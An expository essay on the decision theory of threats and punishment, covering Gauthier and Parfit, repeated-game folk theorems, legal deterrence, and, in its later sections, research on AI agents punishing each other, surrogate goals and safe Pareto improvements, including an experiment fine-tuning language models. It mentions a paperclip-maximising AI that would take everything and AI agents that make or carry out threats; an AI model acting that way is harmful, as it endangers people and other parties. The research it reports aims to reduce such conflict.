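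The weak are an exception. Strong people can exploit them with warnings, since the strong may lose nothing by harming someone who won't make concessions. So weak people with a weapon that could destroy everybody might do better as threat-fulfillers, at least until the strong learned to ignore threats too.

### Gauthier on promises and threats

Parfit was arguing against Gauthier, who held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier considers two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, and once he has had his neighbour's help, he has nothing to gain by returning it. If he always does what is best for him at the time, his neighbour will foresee this and refuse to help, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier's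 solution is that the farmer should keep his word if keeping it leaves him better off than if he had never given it. He could then promise sincerely and get the help.

Gauthier applies the same reasoning to Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a rich man will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make you ill for a day, and you get the money whether or not you drink it. Gauthier thinks you should drink it, because you will be better off than if you had never formed the intention. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* objects that intending to drink is not a promise to yourself that you have to keep, and that Gauthier has not ruled out Parfit's view that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

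Gauthier treats threats differently. Suppose the two farmers share a lane to the public road. One plans to stop helping to maintain it, because he knows that his neighbour needs the lane and will maintain it alone. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails and the neighbour carries it out, he has no usable lane, which is worse for him than maintaining it alone, as he would have done had he never made the threat. Gauthier concludes that carrying out the threat would be irrational, and that a rational person who realises this cannot sincerely make it. He notes that this would make his own earlier defence of nuclear deterrence a mistake. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh summarises the rule as that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect to end up worse off than if you had never formed it.

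If this is right, rational agents will keep promises but won't carry out threats, which is close to what a supporter of the principle wants. But the result depends on judging threats one at a time. Suppose Alice adopts a policy of threatening 100 people and pressing the button on anyone who refuses. If 90 of them pay, she makes $90,000 and spends $5,000 on pressing the button, so she is much better off than without the policy. By the same test, it would be rational for her to press it. Gauthier himself brings policies into his account later in the paper, to deal with harder cases.

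His test also causes trouble for people who ignore threats. A commitment to ignore them is useful only while nobody tests it. If the master forgets himself and demands the coconut, keeping the commitment may leave the other man worse off than if he had never made it. By Gauthier's test, he should then hand the coconut over. He should refuse, however, on a version of Gauthier's view that counts past benefits, if the commitment has already done him enough good. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines that the man would have died long ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. On this version he should refuse and die, even though a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Parfit finds it hard to see why the man has a reason to die for a disposition because it once saved his life.

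Parfit adds an example in which a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. But until it wears off, the man beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If acts were rational whenever they came from a useful disposition, these acts would be rational too.

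### The reply from logical decision theory

Supporters of logical decision theory can accept that the drugged man's acts are irrational, since beating his children does nothing to keep robbers away. They can still defend refusing to give in to threats, because this deters people who can predict it from making them. An agent that follows the theory decides in whichever way gives the best results over all the situations it might face, including those in which somebody threatens it anyway. Suppose that on the island a free life is worth 100, a slave's life is worth 1 and death is worth 0, and there is a 2% chance that the master will one day forget. Ignoring threats is then worth 98 on average, and obeying is worth 1.

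Parfit would agree with the arithmetic and agree that the slave should become a threat-ignorer. But Parfit's slave has to change himself in advance, perhaps by changing his beliefs about rationality. If he hasn't, he will obey when threatened. An agent that follows logical decision theory would refuse without any preparation.

It is less clear what such an agent should do about the coconut. The master made his threat without predicting how the other man would respond, so no refusal could have prevented it. If the other man were certain of this, he would have a good reason to hand the coconut over. One reply is that he can't be certain, and that if he gave in whenever his master made a threat without predicting the response, his master would make such threats more often.

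Nate Soares makes a similar point about people mad enough to carry out threats they know to be useless. He thinks an agent that follows logical decision theory would ignore their threats too, since otherwise other agents would damage their own minds to look equally mad. But he presents this as a strong guess about which agents it would meet. He accepts that an agent could reasonably give in to a real madman if it knew it would never meet anyone who might exploit its willingness to give in.

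Soares also warns that following the theory doesn't make an agent kind. To the suggestion that an AI system which wanted only to make paperclips might leave humanity a few stars, because cooperation is good game theory, Soares replied that it would take everything. It would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if the other player's cooperation depended on its own, because it would get more paperclips that way, but it would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. People who released such a system without being able to tell how it would later treat them would be in much the same position as the rock. The bandits who kill farmers for their grain could also follow logical decision theory without error, and so could Alice, as long as the people she threatened were sure to pay.

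### Who predicts whom

Even perfect prediction doesn't guarantee that threats will fail. Baumann considers agents who can read each other's source code and simulate each other exactly. Bob might refuse to give in to threats, and Alice, foreseeing this, would leave him alone. But at first sight it is just as plausible that Alice binds herself to press the button if Bob doesn't pay, and that Bob, foreseeing this, pays. The outcome depends on which agent adapts their policy to the other's, and Baumann sees no obvious solution. Some people have argued that the worse predictor has the advantage, because if Bob can read Alice's mind and she can't read his, she can bind herself and be sure that he knows it.

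The four steps assume that Alice's policy depends on Bob's. They show that Bob does best to ignore threats if Alice decides whether to threaten him by predicting his response, predicts it accurately enough, and loses something when a threat fails. They don't show what he should do about an agent that has committed itself to threaten him however he responds. Ignoring threats also doesn't protect the 90 people who refused to pay and lost everything because 100 of their neighbours would have paid. Protecting them requires making threats less profitable in some other way, most obviously by punishing Alice.

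## The case for keeping punishment

Alice made $45,000 by threatening 180 people, so a fine of slightly more than $250 per threat would have turned her profit into a loss. If she had been sure she would have to pay it, she would have threatened nobody. The people who gave in would have been protected, and nobody would have needed to collect the fine. But the fine works only because Alice would dislike paying it, so a supporter of the principle has to say what could replace it.

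### Punishment in repeated games

The mathematical case for punishment comes from repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and remember past play. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold him to if he knows what they are doing and responds as well as he can. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, almost any feasible pattern of play that gives every player more than his minimax payoff can last. It lasts because the others will punish anyone who deviates by holding him to his minimax payoff until he has lost more than he gained. The players are then in equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing only his own strategy.

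James Friedman proved a milder version in 1971. If one of his players departs from the pattern, they all return for good to an equilibrium of the single game. Nobody needs a special reason to join in, since each is already doing the best he can given what the others do. But this supports only patterns that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved the stronger theorem for two players who discount the future, and extended it to larger groups under a condition that lets the group reward its punishers.

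Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, introduced optimal penal codes. If a player departs from the agreed path in any way, the others switch to the equilibrium that is worst for that player. Designing such a code is a clear case of pessimising, because it involves ranking the possible equilibria by the offender's utility function and choosing the lowest.

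### Three responses to a defection

Suppose two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma each get 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The discount factor, δ, is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. For example, δ is 0.5 if the players value all rounds equally but have a 50% chance of meeting again after each one.

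Suppose also that either player can "burn" the other, which replaces the usual payoffs for that round. If only one player burns, that player gets −2 and the other gets −5. If both burn, each gets −7. The table shows what happens after one player defects.

| Response to the defection | Defector's payoffs | Victim's payoffs | Lowest δ for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0.5 |
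| The victim burns for ever | 5, −5, −5, −5, … | 0, −2, −2, −2, … | 0.2 |
| The defector does one round of penance | 5, 0, 3, 3, … | 0, 5, 3, 3, … | About 0.67 |

Cooperating for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) if it leads to permanent mutual defection. Multiplying both by 1 − δ, cooperation is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 0.5. If the victim burns for ever, the defector gets −5 instead of 1 in each later round. The condition is then 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) − 5δ, or δ ≥ 0.2.

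In the third response, the defector makes amends by cooperating for one round while his victim defects, and then both cooperate again. Defecting earns him 5 and then 0, whereas cooperating would have earned him 3 in each of those rounds, and later rounds are the same either way. So he will not defect if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, which requires a δ of at least two thirds. He must also prefer the penance to defecting again, which would earn him 1 now instead of 0 but delay the penance to the next round, when he could have been getting 3. He will do the penance if 3δ ≥ 1, which is true whenever δ is at least two thirds.

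Burning fails both the indifference test and the no-influence test. The victim loses 2 points a round and benefits only if burning affects how people choose, which it does only because they hate it. Penance passes both tests, since the victim would want his 5 points even if the offender didn't mind losing them. It also looks like restitution, since the victim lost 3 points to the defection and one round of penance gives him 2 more than cooperation would have.

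It is less clear whether permanent defection passes the indifference test. Each round passes, because defecting against someone who is going to defect gets you 1 instead of 0. But the test also applies to how much harm an agent chooses. Both players would be better off returning to cooperation after a while, and in this model the only reason never to return is that a shorter spell of defection would deter less. A victim who has really stopped trusting the offender has a better reason not to return.

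The defenders' best argument is about players whose δ is between 0.2 and 0.5. The threat of being burned is enough to keep them cooperating, while the prospect of mutual defection is not. Each would get 3 a round instead of 1, and if the threat worked, neither would ever burn the other.

### The bad outcomes that punishment supports

In *Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems*, the blogger jessicata (2023) uses the same mathematics to argue against punishment. In her dialogue, one character wants to punish people who have committed terrible crimes, and the other objects that this pessimises their utility functions. The first appeals to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. The second replies that tit-for-tat merely withholds help sometimes. If players are patient enough, they can keep cooperating without a special punishment. Adding one lowers their minimax payoffs,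 which allows more bad outcomes to last but no more good ones. In the example above, burning lowers the minimax payoff from 1 to −5, and two players could then be stuck at an average of −4 each.

This argument assumes players with unlimited patience. Burning does add a good outcome for players whose δ is 0.3. But punishment can also sustain a bad outcome, which jessicata illustrates with 100 prisoners who each set a dial between 30 and 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials. Everyone sets 99, and if anybody sets a lower number, everyone sets 100 in the next round. A lone prisoner who chooses 30 cools the place by 0.69 degrees for one round and heats it by one degree in the next. So nobody lowers their dial, though they would all be comfortable at 30.

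Many readers found this absurd, partly because two prisoners could end it. If both kept their dials at 30, the temperature would be 98.6 even with everybody else at 100. *Milder temperature makes a hell stable* accepts that the original example isn't robust, but a cooler prison is harder to escape. If the usual temperature were 80, 29 prisoners would have to rebel together to be better off. Another reader simulated agents that mostly kept their strategies but sometimes switched to ones that had worked better. In all ten runs every agent ended up at 30, but the agents had started with random strategies, so the runs don't show how quickly a group would escape if everyone began at 99.

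*Explaining "Hell is Game Theory Folk Theorems"* treats the theorems as neutral because they show which outcomes can last, not which will happen. That seems right, so defenders of punishment have to explain why their punishments would support good rules. The comments also mention mistakes. If a player defects by accident, the pair loses 4 points a round forever under permanent defection, but only 1 point between them from a round of penance.

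### Whether anyone would burn

After a defection, the victim has to decide whether to spend 2 points a round on burning. If he expects to gain nothing from it, he won't, and a defector who foresees this won't be deterred. The threshold of 0.2 therefore matters little unless the victim has a reason to go through with the burning.

One way to get people to carry out punishments is to punish those who don't, then punish anyone who fails to punish them, and so on. Fudenberg and Maskin show that this can fail when punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender. Each new punishment then has to be harsher than the last, but making it longer adds little deterrence for people who discount the future. In their alternative, both players limit each other's payoffs as severely as they can for a fixed number of rounds, then return to cooperation. If either refuses to take part, the punishment starts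 again.

In our example, one round in which both players burn is enough. A player who refuses to burn gets −5 instead of −7, so he saves 2 points now. But in the next round he gets −7 instead of 3, and when δ is 0.2, those 10 lost points are worth 2 points now. He therefore breaks even at 0.2 and does better to burn at any higher δ. The original defector also gains 2 points and loses 10 in the next round, so the threshold for deterring him is the same.

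But this only shows that neither player gains by refusing alone. They could agree to forget the defection and get 3 each straight away. For this reason, *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) is sceptical of punishments that hurt both players. If the players believe that cooperation can last, they are unlikely to give it up just because one of them cheated once.

Ray's notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2006) give an example in which forgiveness prevents cooperation. Two players meet twice. In each round they can get 4 each by cooperating, but either could get 5 by cheating. They also have two stable arrangements, one worth 3 each and one worth 1 each. They plan to cooperate in the first round, then take 3 each in the second if nobody cheated or 1 each if somebody did. Cheating would gain a player 1 and later lose them 2, so the plan seems to work if they care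 enough about the second round. But once somebody has cheated, both would rather have 3 than 1, and if they can talk, they will probably choose 3. Knowing this, each has a reason to cheat in the first round.

Penance doesn't have this problem, because the victim gets a payoff of 5 during it and would lose by agreeing to forget the defection. Farrell had conjectured that only mutual defection would survive renegotiation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme (1986) disproved this in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* by constructing equilibria in which the punisher always profits from punishing. Farrell and Maskin (1989) accept the correction in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* and add that cooperation survives renegotiation at exactly the same discount factors that sustain it without renegotiation.

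A single round of penance doesn't achieve this, since it works only if δ is at least two thirds. Two rounds work down to about 0.58, below which the offender would rather defect again than do them. To get down to 0.5, the players could toss a coin after each round of penance to decide whether the offender has to do another. When δ is exactly 0.5, the offender's expected payoff is then the same as under permanent mutual defection, and the victim still profits.

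So these players lose nothing by following the principle if their δ is at least 0.5. Below that, an offender would rather face permanent defection than do enough penance to deter him. Penance also isn't available in every game. Farrell and Maskin show that it needs a way of playing that leaves the victim at least as well off as under cooperation, and the offender worse off than under cooperation even if he cheats on his penance. A version of stone-paper-scissors where both players lose if they choose the same thing has no such way of playing, and nothing better than ordinary self-interested play survives renegotiation.

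In practice, penance works only if the offender turns up for it and has something the victim wants. A thief who leaves town won't do penance unless somebody can bring him back.

### Deterrence in law

*Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, is the standard analysis of how law deters crime. Becker treated offenders as people who commit a crime when they expect to gain from it. Suppose a thief can steal a bicycle worth $200 to him, and the police catch one thief in ten. If he cares only about his average gain, the penalty must be worth more than $2,000 to deter him. If the police caught one in five, it would only need to be worth more than $1,000. Becker asked which combination of policing and penalties would minimise society's total loss from crime, policing and punishment. He preferred fines to prison where offenders could pay them, because somebody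 else receives the money from a fine, whereas prison harms the prisoner and is paid for by the taxpayer.

Supporters of the principle reply that most of what the law does to offenders has other justifications. Prison keeps a burglar away from other people's houses. A community can exclude someone its members are better off without, and a court can make a thief repay his victim. In Yudkowsky's fiction, dath ilan's government imposes only penalties it would have reason to impose once somebody had broken the law. The dath ilani think ideal agents would ignore any other penalty, and they don't want a civilisation that would stop working if its citizens became more rational.

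Real governments, however, have a reason to carry out deterrent penalties because other citizens are watching. A citizen who dismissed a prison sentence as "only a threat" would still go to prison. Dath ilan's rule has to exclude this reason, just as it would exclude what the gang gains by frightening the rest of the street.

Exclusion needs the same qualification. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) finds that expelling members who defect can promote cooperation, even when the remaining members would prefer not to shrink the group. Expelling someone is pessimising if the others would rather keep him but expel him as a lesson to others, but not if they expel him because they are better off without him.

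Restitution accounts for only $200 of the $2,000 that Becker's bicycle thief has to pay, and the other $1,800 is there to deter. A habitual thief may well have stolen nine other bicycles, in which case the full $2,000 only covers what he took, but a first offender has stolen just one. The state might want the first offender's $1,800 anyway, and would then pass the indifference test, but only as the bandits who wanted grain did. A better answer is to catch more thieves. If the police caught nearly all of them and charged them for the bicycle and the cost of the search, theft would hardly ever be profitable.

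Taxes are partly a payment for services and partly a way to get everyone to contribute to shared benefits, but the state also threatens people who don't pay. Imprisoning a tax evader doesn't bring in the money, and usually leaves him less able to earn it. A government that follows the principle can take what he owes from his bank account, since it wants the money whether or not he minds. It can also deny him some services, though it can't exclude a single household from national defence.

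Hidden income makes it hard to enforce taxes without punishment. Suppose someone owes $10,000 and has a 10% chance of being caught. If he is caught, the government takes the $10,000 and another $5,000 for the cost of the investigation. Evading tax then costs him $1,500 on average and saves him $10,000. To deter him with money alone, the government would have to take more than $100,000. It can avoid this by having employers deduct tax from wages, which leaves much less to hide. Cash businesses are harder to deal with, and the case for punishment is strong there.

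Suppose a woman poisons her husband for his money, and a court is certain that she will never hurt anyone again. The court can take back the inheritance, but she can't compensate her husband, and imprisoning her wouldn't protect anyone from her. If the court imprisons her because her husband's relatives want her to suffer, it violates the principle directly. If it lets her go, other people may conclude that they too can commit one murder without going to prison.

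A supporter could reply that courts are never certain which killers are still dangerous. Locking up everyone who has killed protects the public from those who would kill again, and deters people as a by-product. This is a good reply while that uncertainty lasts. If prediction improved, a court that locked people up only to protect the public would have to release the harmless ones, and anyone who could show in advance that they would want to kill only one person would have little to fear. The court could still charge them for the investigation and tell their neighbours what they did, but this may not deter someone who stands to inherit enough money from the killing.

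A country that has already lost its cities to a nuclear attack gains nothing by destroying the attacker's cities. As in Kavka's example, the principle forbids it from threatening or carrying out this retaliation. The country may still destroy missiles that the attacker hasn't launched, since it would want to do so even if the attacker didn't mind losing them.

Repeated games offer little help here, because there may be no later round. *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses the chainstore paradox, in which even a long series of encounters doesn't make retaliation credible. If everyone knows which encounter is the last, nobody has a reason to retaliate in it. Retaliating in the second-to-last encounter then can't change what happens in the last, so nobody has a reason to retaliate there either, and so on back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin show that a small chance that a player is "crazy",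 and would retaliate regardless, can restore cooperation in a long series, since even a sane player then gains by letting others believe they might be crazy.

A country might be able to rely on such doubts without intending to retaliate. If an attack would gain the aggressor 10 and retaliation would make it lose 1,000, believing that the chance of retaliation is slightly more than 1% is enough to deter it. The country could keep its missiles, say nothing about its plans and privately resolve never to fire at a city. This may work between governments that can't read each other's minds, but not between agents that can predict each other accurately, and the silence it requires comes close to deception. The alternatives are shooting down missiles and sheltering the population, which both reduce what an attacker can achieve. If these defences aren't good enough, following the principle could lead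 to a war that a threat would have prevented, which is probably its most serious drawback.

### Licensed punishment between AI systems

Some researchers who study conflict between AI systems would allow punishment by prior agreement. Suppose two developers with different goals are each about to release a learning agent to act for them. They first agree on a joint welfare function, which scores outcomes by how well both developers do, perhaps by adding their payoffs. Each builds an agent that aims for the highest joint score and punishes the other agent for departing from that plan. If the punishments are severe enough, neither developer gains by secretly releasing a more selfish agent.

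The folk theorem supports this proposal but also creates a problem for it. Many pairs of agents could be in equilibrium with each other, and an agent from one pair may do very badly against an agent from another. The researchers illustrate this with a repeated game of Chicken in which one player has more to gain than the other. If the players take turns to swerve, their payoffs average 1.75 and 0.5 a round. If the first player swerves 12 times for every 7 times that the second does, both average about 0.9. Each arrangement has some claim to be fair. But an agent trained to take turns will sometimes drive straight on when the other arrangement requires it to swerve, and an agent trained on that arrangement may punish it for cheating, which is how Kokotajlo's two systems ended up at war.

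The agents may also have different beliefs about each other. Suppose the target loses 10 units of utility if it gives in to a threat and 40 if the threat is carried out. It should give in if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed is more than 25%. A threatener that assumes the target puts this chance at 30% will commit itself, expecting the target to give in. But if the target actually puts it at 20%, it will refuse, and the threatener will carry out the threat. In the researchers' model this never happens when both agents start from the same probabilities, so they suggest that developers agree in advance on how their agents should form beliefs from evidence that both can see.

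One critic doubted that agents which punish each other maximise a joint welfare function, since carrying out a punishment usually lowers it. The defenders replied that teams of people also agree on a goal and penalise members who work against it. The critic also pointed out that developers who can coordinate this closely could build one agent instead of two. The defenders replied that having several agents avoids a single point of failure and prevents power from concentrating, and that developers may be able to agree on a few rules for dangerous situations without agreeing on everything.

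Developers who accepted the principle could adopt the proposal without having their agents burn each other. They could license only penance, fix the size of each payment in advance, and have their agents stop cooperating with any agent that refused to pay. A mistaken accusation would then cost the accused a payment and might end the cooperation, but it wouldn't start a war. Agents that discounted the future heavily would need a harsher punishment to keep them cooperating, and their developers would have to decide whether the extra cooperation was worth the risk of a punishment that neither side had meant to provoke.

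## The case for making threats harmless

Supporters of the principle and supporters of punishment both want to make threats rare. A third group wants to limit the damage when agents make threats anyway and carry them out.

The potential savings are large. Suppose Alice can spend $500 to destroy $10,000 of Bob's money, and she demands $1,000 not to do it. If Bob gives in to 40% of such threats and Alice always carries out the rest, each threat costs him $6,400 on average: $400 in payments to Alice and $6,000 in destroyed money. If Alice responded to his refusals by attacking something he didn't care about, he would save that $6,000 and she would be no worse off.

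### How a surrogate goal works

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann, 2017) suggests a way to do this and credits Caspar Oesterheld with the original idea. Suppose Bob wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Alice might threaten to kill him unless he pays her. Bob therefore changes his utility function from *U* to *U*′ = *U* + *V*, where *V* is hugely negative if anyone makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, and zero otherwise. Such spheres practically never occur, so the new goal hardly affects his daily life. But Alice can now threaten to make one. If Bob refuses to pay and she carries out that threat, she makes the sphere and he stays alive.

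Few people could change their own goals like this, though Baumann wonders whether anger at flag-burning works similarly, since burning a flag doesn't harm the country. He thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems, whose developers could include the extra goal from the start.

Alice will switch to threatening the surrogate goal only if that pays at least as well. Suppose Bob's surrogate goal is to stop her from burning $500 of her own money, which costs her exactly as much as pressing the button. If Bob gives in to 40% of either kind of threat, she makes 0.4 × $1,000 − 0.6 × $500 = $100 on average with either. If he gave in to only 30% of threats to burn money, she would lose $50 on average and would threaten to press the button instead. If he gave in to 50%, she would make $250 on average, and some threats that had not been worth making would become profitable. Bob therefore has to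 give in to the new threat exactly as often as he did to the old one.

Even then, Alice has no positive reason to switch. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) mentions the remedy of making the target slightly less likely to give in to threats against what it really cares about. But a threatener who overlooks the surrogate goal then meets more resistance and carries out more of those threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes another remedy in its research agenda. Bob could respond to a threat to burn $490 as he would to a $500 press of the button, so that Alice saves a little by choosing the harmless threat.

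A surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion. Bob still loses $400 per threat on average, and Alice can use the money to threaten more people. He could avoid this loss by ignoring all threats, but that would reduce her income, so she might punish him for this policy by harming something he already cared about. A surrogate goal that leaves her profits unchanged gives her no reason to punish him for adopting it. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and tougher measures afterwards, so that any punishment for those measures targets the surrogate.

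### How surrogate goals can fail

The device works only if Alice believes that Bob really dislikes platinum spheres. If she thinks it is a trick, she will threaten his life as before. He still wants to live, so he will respond as he always did and be no worse off for having tried. He could pretend to mind about spheres and then ignore threats to make them, but if she realised this, she would go back to threatening his life. Even an honest Bob has a problem, because once he really hates spheres, he would rather nobody knew. Baumann therefore advises announcing the change before making it. Agents that can inspect or simulate one another could check the goal for themselves.

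Alice may also prefer to threaten the original target, or threaten both at once to put more pressure on Bob. If *V* got worse as the sphere got bigger, she could increase the pressure by threatening a larger sphere instead of adding a death threat. Bob's family is a harder problem, because a threat to kill him frightens all of them, whereas a sphere frightens only him. Alice may therefore get more money by threatening his life. His relatives could adopt the same surrogate goal, but a cousin who cared only slightly about Bob might then have to pay to prevent spheres aimed at somebody else.

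The surrogate goal must not encourage more threats either. Unlike murder, making a platinum sphere is legal, which makes it more attractive to a threatener. But a solid sphere of that size would weigh about 880 kg and contain tens of millions of dollars' worth of platinum, so most extortionists couldn't afford it. Which effect is stronger would depend on the price of platinum and on the threatener. Burning money is better because the amount can match whatever the original threat would have cost.

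Finally, Bob might want to get rid of his new goal. Threats to make spheres are terrible under *U*′, and the easiest way to stop them is to stop caring about spheres. Alice would then go back to threatening his life. Yudkowsky raised this objection, and Baumann replied that Bob could also give himself a strong desire to keep the goal. One commenter on *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* doubted that this would be enough, since an agent that couldn't edit the goal might change its decision theory instead, or even destroy itself to escape the threats. The commenter preferred a surrogate goal of preventing something that happens naturally and is easy to prevent, so the agent would have a reason to keep the goal even if nobody threatened it.

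An agent that follows logical decision theory may not need a new goal. If treating a threat to make spheres as if it were a death threat is the best policy by *U*'s standards, the agent can adopt that policy. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes the similar point that a threatener cares about how often the target gives in, whatever the target's preferences are.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal that works is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how agents play a game that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have played otherwise. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the general idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament lets a commission decide whether to demand the desert. Each commission will also raise an army, because an unarmed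 country facing an armed one would be invaded. If both countries send armies to claim the desert, they fight a terrible war.

The parliaments can do better by instructing their commissions not to raise armies and to treat the outcome where both demand the desert as if it were as bad as the war. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions are told to use | What the countries really get without armies |
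|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5, −5 | −5, −5 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. The only difference is that when both demand the desert, each country gets 1 instead of −5. Each parliament's instructions apply only if the other parliament gives matching ones, since otherwise one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

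This argument assumes two things about the commissions. First, they ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, which is why the unarmed options don't affect how they play the original game. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and in the zero and unit of each player's utility function.

The improvement is "safe" because the parliaments don't have to agree on how likely war is. Suppose each is 90% sure that the other country will back down, and expects war otherwise. Each expects a payoff of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 from the original game. Both would therefore refuse to toss a coin for the desert, which is worth only 1 on average, even though they can't both be right about the other country backing down. But both would accept the new instructions, which raise each country's expected payoff to 0.9 × 2 +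 0.1 × 1 = 1.9.

In the longer journal version of the paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In their example, two robots share a resource. One is tempted to steal it, so the other guards it closely, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner commits it to not stealing, the second no longer has to guard the resource.

The commissions have to treat a harmless outcome as a disaster, which could be hard to make them do. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this in some games by changing the real payoffs. In their version of Chicken, both players get −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and himself 0, so he would never normally do it.

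The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and let what they wrote determine what they do. If only the first writes "dare", the second concedes and receives 3 of the first player's 8, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, which gives each an average payoff of −2. Every payoff in the new game is halfway between the old one and 5, so the players have the same incentives to dare or swerve as before. In randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and more valuable.

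### Why each side might agree

Both sides gain if they adopt a safe Pareto improvement together, but each may worry about offering one. If Bobbesia knows that a clash will be harmless, it has less reason to back down. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study when each side would choose to take part without knowing what the other will do. They consider bargaining between computer programs that can read each other's code.

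In one example, two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their owners to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. Both owners get nothing if the assistants choose different slots. Each owner can use a program that bargains exactly as it otherwise would but proposes something better if bargaining fails. If both programs make the same proposal, they accept it. Using such a program leaves its owner no worse off, provided other programs don't bargain harder against it.

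But the owners might propose different improvements, and then they would face the same problem again. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Each owner works out the least that each of them would get from any efficient agreement, meaning one that can't be made better for one owner without making it worse for the other. Here that is 1 each, which they can get from slot 3. Under the paper's assumptions, each owner does at least as well by being willing to fall back to those payoffs. The fallback gives the other owner no more than she would have got by giving in completely, so offering it shouldn't reward her for being stubborn. The owners can therefore avoid the worst outcome without agreeing on what is fair, although they may not get anything better than the fallback.

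Much here depends on the assumption that nobody bargains harder. Suppose the second owner thinks there is a 25% chance that the first will accept whichever slot she names, and a 75% chance that he will insist on slot 1. Naming slot 1 gets her 1 for certain. Without a fallback, insisting on slot 2 is worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, so she gives in. With the fallback, it is worth 0.75 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5, so she insists. If the first owner was going to insist on slot 1, he now gets 1 instead of 3.

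The Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges this problem and thinks the algorithm needs to change, because it offers the fallback unconditionally. A safer program would offer the fallback only to an opponent who demands no more than she would have demanded without it. However, this requires knowing how she would have behaved in a situation that never arose.

Oesterheld himself has also pointed out a gap in the justification for these schemes. A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone than the original way of playing, but this doesn't show that it is better than every alternative. Without a surrogate goal, Bob gives in 40% of the time and loses everything when he refuses. The surrogate goal improves on that, but if Alice could predict him almost perfectly and threatened only people who would pay, he might do better still by never giving in.

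### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to language models. They collected 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the company's own money. They wanted the model, when advising the person under threat, to recommend giving in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had previously recommended giving in to the ordinary one. They estimated these rates from 20 answers per scenario.

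The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was to explain surrogate goals in a prompt and ask the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, mostly on examples that paired a surrogate threat with an answer to the corresponding ordinary threat. The third used three separate prompts to have the model check whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and respond to the rewritten version. The last of these prompts didn't mention surrogate goals. The fourth was the same as the third, except that the researchers fine-tuned a model to do the rewriting.

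The researchers also tested the models on 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. A model that started protecting banknotes from ordinary fires would have been applying the surrogate goal too broadly.

| Method | How well responses to the two threats matched | Average change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the others | Slightly over 5 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning, over 10 without |
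| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three prompts | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus, but not GPT-4, much worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because Claude refused to answer more often. The other methods had little or no effect on these tests. The researchers favour the three-prompt method overall because it had the fewest side effects. It also has a theoretical advantage, since a model that knows it is facing a surrogate threat may refuse just because nobody will get hurt.

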